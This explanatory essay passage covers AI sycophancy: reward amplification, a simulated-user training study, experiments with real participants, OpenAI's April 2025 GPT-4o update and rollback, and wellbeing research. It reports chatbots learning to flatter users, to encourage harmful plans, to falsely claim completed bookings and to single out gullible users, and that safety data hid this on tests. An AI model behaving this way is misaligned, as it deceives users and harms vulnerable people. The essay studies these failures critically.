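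The table shows results for three public datasets of human preferences. Each figure is the percentage of answer pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
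| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated in cases where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF reasonably well, but not Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. The preference among Arena voters also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones.

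Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena, matters most for consumer products. A pre-release version of GPT-4o did unexpectedly well there, and the site's voters judge answers much as ChatGPT's users do in side-by-side comparisons. When the answers responded to an invalid moral claim, the Community Alignment annotators, who took part in a study of differing values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Human feedback can evidently catch excessive agreement, depending on whom the company asks and what it asks them to judge.

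Even a weak preference can produce a strong habit. Developers usually train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of such training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, π(y) is its probability after training, and r(y) is its score. Take again the flattering answer that wins 60 per cent of comparisons and so leads by 0.41 in score. Suppose the original model gives each answer half the time. With β at 1, the trained model flatters 60 per cent of the time, but with β at 0.1, it flatters 98 per cent of the time, although nobody's taste has changed.

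*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this amplification formally, measuring sycophancy on prompts in which the user takes a false position. It also covers Chai's method of having a reward model pick among several answers. The more answers there are, the more strongly this selects for whatever the reward model favours. The same mathematics amplifies good preferences, so if 60 per cent of people preferred the plain answer, the strongly trained model would give it 98 per cent of the time.

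### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the ratings of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate roughly 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot replied to each situation, and a second language model, prompted to act as the user, rated the reply. The team then trained the chatbot to make conversations with especially high ratings more likely and those with especially low ratings less likely. They repeated this process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

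The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected ratings to reward harm:

- In therapy-style chats, the user wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs or steal, and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to encourage it and sometimes to explain how.
- In booking chats, the chatbot's booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.
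- In advice chats, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political chats, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and the training method could only reinforce replies the chatbot had already produced by chance.

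It is implausible that every therapy user would reward bad advice, so the team reran that setting with two groups. Most users were independent and rated sound advice highly. A minority rewarded encouragement, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority made up only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it advised everyone else properly. It did so even when the notes did not describe the minority as gullible.

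A chatbot can raise its average approval by treating even a small minority of users differently. Suppose 98 per cent of users like sound advice, 2 per cent like encouragement, and each gives 1 point for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes averages 1.00. A smaller minority would make the gain smaller but wouldn't eliminate it. A company that looked only at average approval would see a small improvement.

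Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem had gone away. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested versions of this filter that used a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm score, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the therapy and political chats, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that passed. In the booking chats, the chatbot stopped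 lying about reservations and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. When the team let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent.

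No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward the behaviour they were worried about. The experiment therefore shows how such ratings affect training, but it doesn't measure how often real people give them. Real users might also complain the next day, cancel a subscription or discover that their hotel booking doesn't exist. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in their advice setting was unrealistic. They reproduced the main result on Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

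A chatbot's ability to target the person rating it also depends on what it knows about them. Paid annotators are normally anonymous to the model, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. A consumer chatbot, however, may have a profile of its user or a record of earlier chats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 commercial and open models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message designed to invite agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. The experiment cannot show whether training on approval taught the models to adapt their answers to the user.

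### Why people prefer answers that serve them worse

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) provides the best evidence from real people. The team first found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often, on average, than people did. For 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

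These rates exclude answers that took no clear side. They typically include only 885 of a model's answers to the 3,027 general requests for advice, so the headline figure understates how often the models gave neutral or mixed answers.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute based on one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical chatbot. The supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do.

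After the live chats, people who had talked with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants still rated the supportive answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return with similar questions.

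The team did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as support. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more doubtful, instead of flattery making them more certain. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and the team did not observe whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again. Random assignment still makes it likely that the answers caused the difference. A company that trained on these quality ratings would reward the supportive chatbot.

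*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, offers one explanation for this preference in a model of online platforms. Companies infer what people want from their behaviour, which works only if that behaviour reflects what they want. In the model, users have impulsive preferences, which drive their moment-to-moment decisions to continue or stop, and reflective preferences, which they use to judge whether the time was well spent. A platform observes behaviour that results from both, so even a company that wants to make its users better off may optimise for the impulsive preferences.

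A simplified example with invented numbers shows how engagement can rise while the value to the user falls. Suppose each answer has a probability p of drawing the user on impulse into asking for another, is worth v to the user on reflection, and takes up time worth c. The user then reads 1/(1 − p) answers on average, and the average session has a net value of (v − c)/(1 − p). If c is 1, a frank chatbot with p = 0.5 and v = 3 averages 2 answers per session, for a net value of 4. A flattering chatbot with p = 0.8 and v = 1.2 averages 5 answers, for a net value of 1.

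The flattering chatbot gets two and a half times as much use as the frank one but provides a quarter of the benefit. Users still have a good reason to open it, since a session worth 1 is better than nothing, so measuring whether they return would not reveal the loss. If the company improved the frank chatbot's answers, however, more people would find it worth opening, and both use and benefit would rise. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's analysis, whether an increase in engagement helps users depends on which feature of the content produced it.

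The model fits someone who knows at midnight that they should have stopped an hour ago. It fits the participants in Cheng's experiments less well, because many of them described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" and did not seem to be giving in to a temptation they would later regret. The supportive answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less reason to notice its absence. A company could detect regret by surveying users a day later, but not a harm that users don't know about.

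Anthropic found a similar pattern in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations on the company's consumer service from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that Claude might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Severe cases were rare. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would mean about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of use but very little of the risk.

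Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The correlation doesn't show that risky answers caused the higher ratings, since people who ask about relationships may rate differently from people who ask about code. But a developer who trained on those ratings without correcting for the correlation would reward risky conversations more than safe ones.

### Sycophancy from kindness and warmth

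A company can also produce sycophancy without user feedback, by using an automatic judge to reward good manners. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the team then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores, using one scheme that favoured the quality and another that favoured its opposite.

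After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for those trained towards the opposites. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10, and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce sycophancy; of 20 chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it. Given that selection, an average gap of 3 points is modest, and it can't be used to estimate how much sycophancy such judges cause in commercial chatbots.

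Training for a warm tone had a larger effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the results and tested them on questions with verifiable answers. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general trivia.

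The gap in error rates between the warm and original versions widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. When the user said they were sad but stated no false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort often mention sadness, so they may be the most exposed to this loss of accuracy.

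Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on answers rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral, to test whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The neutral answers may have differed from the warm ones in other ways too, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the conversations or the training procedure caused the warm models' additional errors.

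To separate tone from content, Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with supportive and critical replies, each written in both a friendly and a machine-like style. Supportive content changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the friendly tone made no significant difference to either. A developer could therefore train on warm answers that correct the user, instead of making existing answers warmer and risking a change in their content.

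The developer would also have to test for the problem specifically, because standard tests would not have revealed it in four of the five warm models. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates.

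## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the testers who were overruled

OpenAI ran into several of these problems at once in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over the objection of its Model Behavior team. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. The main public sources on the decision are two OpenAI posts, published on 29 April and 2 May, and an investigation Hill and Valentino-DeVries published that November. They broadly agree on what happened but differ on how clearly staff had identified the fault before the launch.

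### The decision to launch

OpenAI's leaders had seen a warning sign in March, when Sam Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before. No published account says whether anyone raised them when OpenAI was deciding on the April update.

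For that update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes. They wanted to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition, as well as memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Of the versions that scored best for intelligence and safety, one that staff came to call HH clearly won the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. In its two posts, OpenAI said that test users liked the new version but did not mention the higher rate of return.

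OpenAI had already cited users' preferences when it updated GPT-4o in August 2024. According to its *Model Release Notes*, experiments and feedback showed that people tended to prefer the new version. The company admitted that it was still working out how to measure and describe the differences in the model's behaviour.

HH then went to the Model Behavior team for the "vibe check". This team had helped change ChatGPT's voice from a cautious robot's to a warm friend's, so it was unlikely to object to warmth itself. One member said HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

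Some expert testers disliked the update, but it had done well in every formal test, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI wrote that it went ahead "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Nick Turley oversaw the update but may not have made the final decision.

### Rollout, patch and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". OpenAI told users in the release notes that GPT-4o had become "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. This may be a more favourable description of the eagerness that had bothered the Model Behavior team. OpenAI later said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's post.

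Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A more worrying screenshot appeared to show a user saying they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals, and ChatGPT replying that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. When an editor at The Verge entered the same text, ChatGPT gave a more measured reply, according to a copy of The Verge's report on the site techyes. A chatbot's answer to the same message can vary from one attempt to the next, and also depends on the user's settings and saved memories. If the screenshot is genuine, it shows that HH could respond this way, but it doesn't show how often HH did so.

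Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday 27 April, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the normally hidden instructions that it places before every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new wording, using copies that someone else had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

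Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, at first blamed the original prompt. OpenAI later said that the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, as Willison noted in an update, and that the new prompt was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder (2025), explained that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numbers it learned during training, so a new prompt can't fully remove it.

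On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and the company began restoring an earlier version of the model. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be complete for paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

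### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI gave its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the Tuesday. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. As a result, it said, the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere answers.

The post of 2 May was more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal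 had.

Changes that seem harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer's total reward is 0.30 higher than a flattering answer's, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.12. After any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.18. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. Suppose also that the original model gives each answer half the time and that β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. Under the formula introduced earlier for training with a penalty, the trained model flatters 5 per cent of the time with none of the changes, 14 per cent with any one of them, and 65 per cent with all three. A test for sycophancy would detect even the rise from 5 to 14 per cent, but OpenAI had no such test in its launch process.

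The Times gave a simpler account, in which teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's post, which also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But the company called its findings an "early assessment", and neither account describes an experiment in which engineers retrained HH without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal and how much from the other changes. Training on user approval was also not new, since OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers.

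In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) suggested why the thumbs signal might have had so much influence. He thought OpenAI had probably trained a reward model to predict clicks on single answers, and that this reward was too easy to maximise. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always raises the simplest one. "Always" is probably too strong, but a model can add praise to almost any answer, while it may not be able to solve a harder mathematics problem. Meta had a similar problem when its chatbot learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye.

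Lambert also quoted John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Someone comparing two replies to their own business plan has pride at stake, unlike a stranger. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

OpenAI was less sure about the role of memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Lambert pointed out that this is difficult to test, because a company would have to invent test users with realistic histories, and no set of them could represent everyone. A later experiment with user profiles by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes it more plausible that memory worsens sycophancy, although it did not test ChatGPT's memory feature or HH.

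### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI was working on a sycophancy evaluation but did not yet have one in use. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI was not using one.

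The safety evaluations that could block a release were also unlikely to catch the fault, because they mostly focused on malicious users. Someone who sincerely asks for an opinion on a bad business plan is not malicious, so such a test would not flag the exchange.

The A/B test had the same flaw as GPT-4o's earlier success on LM Arena. OpenAI had trained HH to earn users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it, so the company learned very little from the win about whether HH was sycophantic. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

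Test users liked HH, but the public mocked it within days. There are two possible explanations, though neither has direct evidence behind it because OpenAI has not published the test results. The first is the difference in numbers. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in a thousand disliked HH enough to complain, there would be half a million complaints. A test group of 50,000 would include only 50 such people, and mild approval from the rest could easily outweigh them. The second is that test users saw only their own conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT calls brilliant may be pleased until they see screenshots of it saying the same to other people.

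Only the hands-on testing found a problem, but a bad result there did not block a release. The Model Behavior team could say that HH's language was over the top, but without an evaluation it could not say, for example, how often HH endorsed bad plans compared with the model it would replace.

### Whether staff had named the problem

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". It said some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. But according to the three employees who spoke to the Times, the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overrode a warning about a specific fault that models were supposed to avoid under its own Model Spec, rather than just the vague unease in OpenAI's account.

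OpenAI wrote its post only a week after the events, with access to its Slack messages, test reports and launch documents. It had an obvious interest in making the testers' warning sound vague, because that made the mistake easier to forgive. But it admitted that the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The employees could describe conversations among colleagues that a formal test report might omit. Three independent recollections of the channel would be better evidence than one, but the employees may have discussed it among themselves. They also spoke after the update had become notorious, so hindsight could have led them to remember a complaint about tone as a complaint about sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the channel before the launch in their narrative but give no date for it and quote none of its messages.

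Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI also wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Slack channel could have been part of that discussion. The team might have talked about sycophancy there and then reported only an odd tone in the formal hands-on test. OpenAI's hands-on testers may also have included people outside the Model Behavior team. Joanne Jang, who led the team, answered questions on Reddit just after the rollback. VentureBeat (2025) reported that she acknowledged an internal debate about how much personality was too much, but its account of the session includes no mention of her team objecting to the launch.

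Most likely, some staff had named the problem before the launch, and OpenAI's statement is accurate only in a narrow sense. "Over-the-top" validation is sycophancy, whatever the testers called it, and a concern about "tone and style" could easily refer to the same thing. This conclusion assumes that the channel existed before 24 April. OpenAI's records may include the channel's creation date and messages, which would settle the matter. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention.

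Some later retellings are less careful than either original. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, claims that OpenAI had told the testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't say whether anyone had instructed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes managers overriding the warning because engagement metrics took priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attributed the decision more broadly to "performance metrics". HH did better on daily return, but it also scored well on the offline evaluations, and users preferred its answers. The available evidence doesn't show which of these persuaded the decision-makers.

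### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored model only as an earlier version of GPT-4o with "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the version from late March. The DeepLearning.AI article instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024, but gives no source.

OpenAI's release notes support the Times's account. They list updates to GPT-4o on 27 March and 25 April 2025, with none in between, and on 29 April the company announced that it had reverted "the most recent update". Undoing only that update would bring back the March version. Going back to the November version would also have undone the January and March updates, including their improvements in science and coding. According to the Times, OpenAI chose GG to keep the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

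The November date may have come from the way OpenAI names its models for developers. Some versions get a fixed name that includes a date, while "chatgpt-4o-latest" refers to whichever version is current. OpenAI released the March version to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and said a dated version would follow. One user thought it never did, in *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user guessed that OpenAI had withdrawn the March version over sycophancy, which conflicts with the Times and the release notes. Anyone looking for the last dated version before April could have found November's and assumed OpenAI had gone back to it.

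The restored version, GG, was sycophantic too. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered both HH and GG. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) called the restored model "less sycophantic", which may well be true compared with HH. But readers of OpenAI's announcement could reasonably have thought the problem was over.

Most people used GG for much longer than HH. GG was the default for four weeks before the update and again from 29 April. OpenAI's release notes list no further change to GPT-4o's personality before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August, although the company may have made changes it did not list. By these dates, HH was the default for less than a week and GG for about four months in total.

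Choosing GG was effectively a second launch decision, and this time the objection was specific, since Altman had publicly named the fault and users had supplied plenty of examples. OpenAI again accepted a fault in the model's personality to keep its technical gains. It had a reasonable case for doing so, because GG was already running reliably and had drawn fewer complaints, while an older version would have been worse at tasks many people relied on. But OpenAI did not explain this trade-off to users in either post.

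### The case for launching

Lambert defended the decision to release HH as an understandable mistake. He estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them favoured HH. Researchers often find a new model odd without being able to say why, and many such models turn out to be acceptable. A company that blocked every update someone found odd would release very few.

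This argument can hold even if most of the testers' warnings are false alarms, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 5 per cent of candidate models have a serious fault in their behaviour, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty models and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 candidates, they would be uneasy about 40 faulty models and 190 sound ones, so they would be right only about 17 per cent of the time. Even so, a company should hold back a model that makes them uneasy if releasing a faulty one would do more than about five times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That is plausible for ChatGPT, which some 500 million people use each week.

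OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers, although it described the choice as one between launching the update and withholding it. Engineers could have tested HH against the Model Spec's standard for factual questions, or given HH and GG a few hundred bad plans and counted how many each one praised. Neither test would have needed new research, although OpenAI would still have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much.

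The weakest part of the defence is its reliance on the A/B test. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest error was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Good scores in mathematics and coding were evidence that HH had improved at those subjects. But the Model Behavior team objected that HH was too geared toward winning approval, and approval from test users was no evidence against that.

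Lambert rejected a more serious charge, which he said several respected people in AI believed, that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because of the reaction. His conversations with people who train model behaviour at leading companies suggested that retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and that they worried more about which sensitive requests a model should refuse. This is useful evidence about the people who train models, but product managers also influence which model the company releases, and Turley's team was watching how often users returned. OpenAI could therefore have chosen a version that flattered people and brought them back without anyone there wanting flattery.

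HH may also have been the better assistant for most purposes. Lambert suggested it might have been far better in most conversations and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. Jang said some users enjoyed the outgoing personality of the recent GPT-4o and found it helpful for brainstorming and design. OpenAI has not published results by type of conversation, so the number of people who were better off with HH is unknown.

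OpenAI's response is easier to defend than the launch. It changed the system prompt within three days of completing the rollout, began the rollback the next day, and publicly admitted its mistake. In its second post, OpenAI described how it trains and tests its models, in detail that its competitors rarely offered, and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics looked good. Lambert expected the post to become a standard reference on how AI companies make such decisions.

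However, the speed of the reversal depended on how obvious the flattery was. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". HH praised absurd ideas so lavishly that users posted the results as jokes. OpenAI went back to GG, which flattered users more mildly and had been in use for a month without a comparable outcry.

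## Whether heavy chatbot use harms people

The case against tuning chatbots for engagement rests partly on the claim that heavy use can harm people. Several studies have found that the heaviest users are lonelier or more dependent on the chatbot than other users. It is harder to show that the chatbot caused this, because people who are already lonely have more reason to talk to one.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

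OpenAI began studying its users' emotional wellbeing after it demonstrated advanced voice mode, a feature for spoken conversation with ChatGPT, in May 2024. Outside testers said "thank you" to the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with the MIT Media Lab on a study of ordinary ChatGPT use and a month-long randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

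The study of ordinary use compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users as controls. Each heavy user had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on at least one day of the study period. In November 2024, 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 controls answered a short survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone.

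The team also had a language model check more than 3 million conversations, which no person read, for emotional signs such as affection, loneliness or pet names. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most showed a typical sign in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or fell for most heavy users but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the rise.

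The team recruited 2,539 people for the trial and gave them new ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text only, a voice with a warm and "engaging" manner, or a voice with a neutral, professional one. They also assigned each person one of three daily tasks: discussing a personal topic such as a treasured memory, discussing an impersonal one such as budgeting, or talking about anything. This made nine conditions, each with about 109 of the people who finished.

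Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, both from 1 to 5. The team took its starting measurements of dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so a person's starting level included any dependence that had developed by then.

On average, participants were less lonely after the four weeks and also socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The holidays, for instance, could have affected everyone's social life.

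### What the trial randomised

The trial assigned people to a kind of chatbot and a kind of task, so it can show whether either made a difference. The March 2025 version of the separate paper on the trial, Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. The revised version reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

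There was good reason to doubt the earlier result. Random assignment makes groups similar only if researchers compare everyone they assigned. People assigned to a voice chose to spend longer with it, so holding time constant compares people who are no longer alike. Someone who talks to a plain text chatbot for twenty minutes a day may be lonelier to begin with than someone who spends the same time with an attractive voice.

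With about 327 people using each version, the trial could reliably detect only an average difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. It would probably have missed a smaller effect, or a large one confined to a few people, so the revised result doesn't prove that a chatbot's manner makes no difference.

The trial's best-known finding concerns heavy use, although nobody was assigned to use the chatbot heavily. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes, but a few used it for far longer. People who used ChatGPT longer had worse outcomes whichever version they were given. The heaviest-using tenth socialised less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Across all participants, the correlation between total time and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change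 (the square of the correlation).

Causation could partly run the other way. People who socialised little at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. This link is too weak to explain the whole pattern, and longer use still predicted less socialising after Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting level. But this adjustment can't account for events during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have seen fewer people and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

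The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task. This is weak evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how long people use it, but the group had fewer than a hundred people spread over nine conditions, so the result could easily be chance.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. The table shows these shares as numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

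| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The figures also cover a single week. If different people are in crisis from week to week, the number affected over a year would be higher.

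To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and had outside clinicians review the definitions. Its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of real conversations. The company cautions that the figures may change substantially as its methods improve, and that a system sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag some people who are well.

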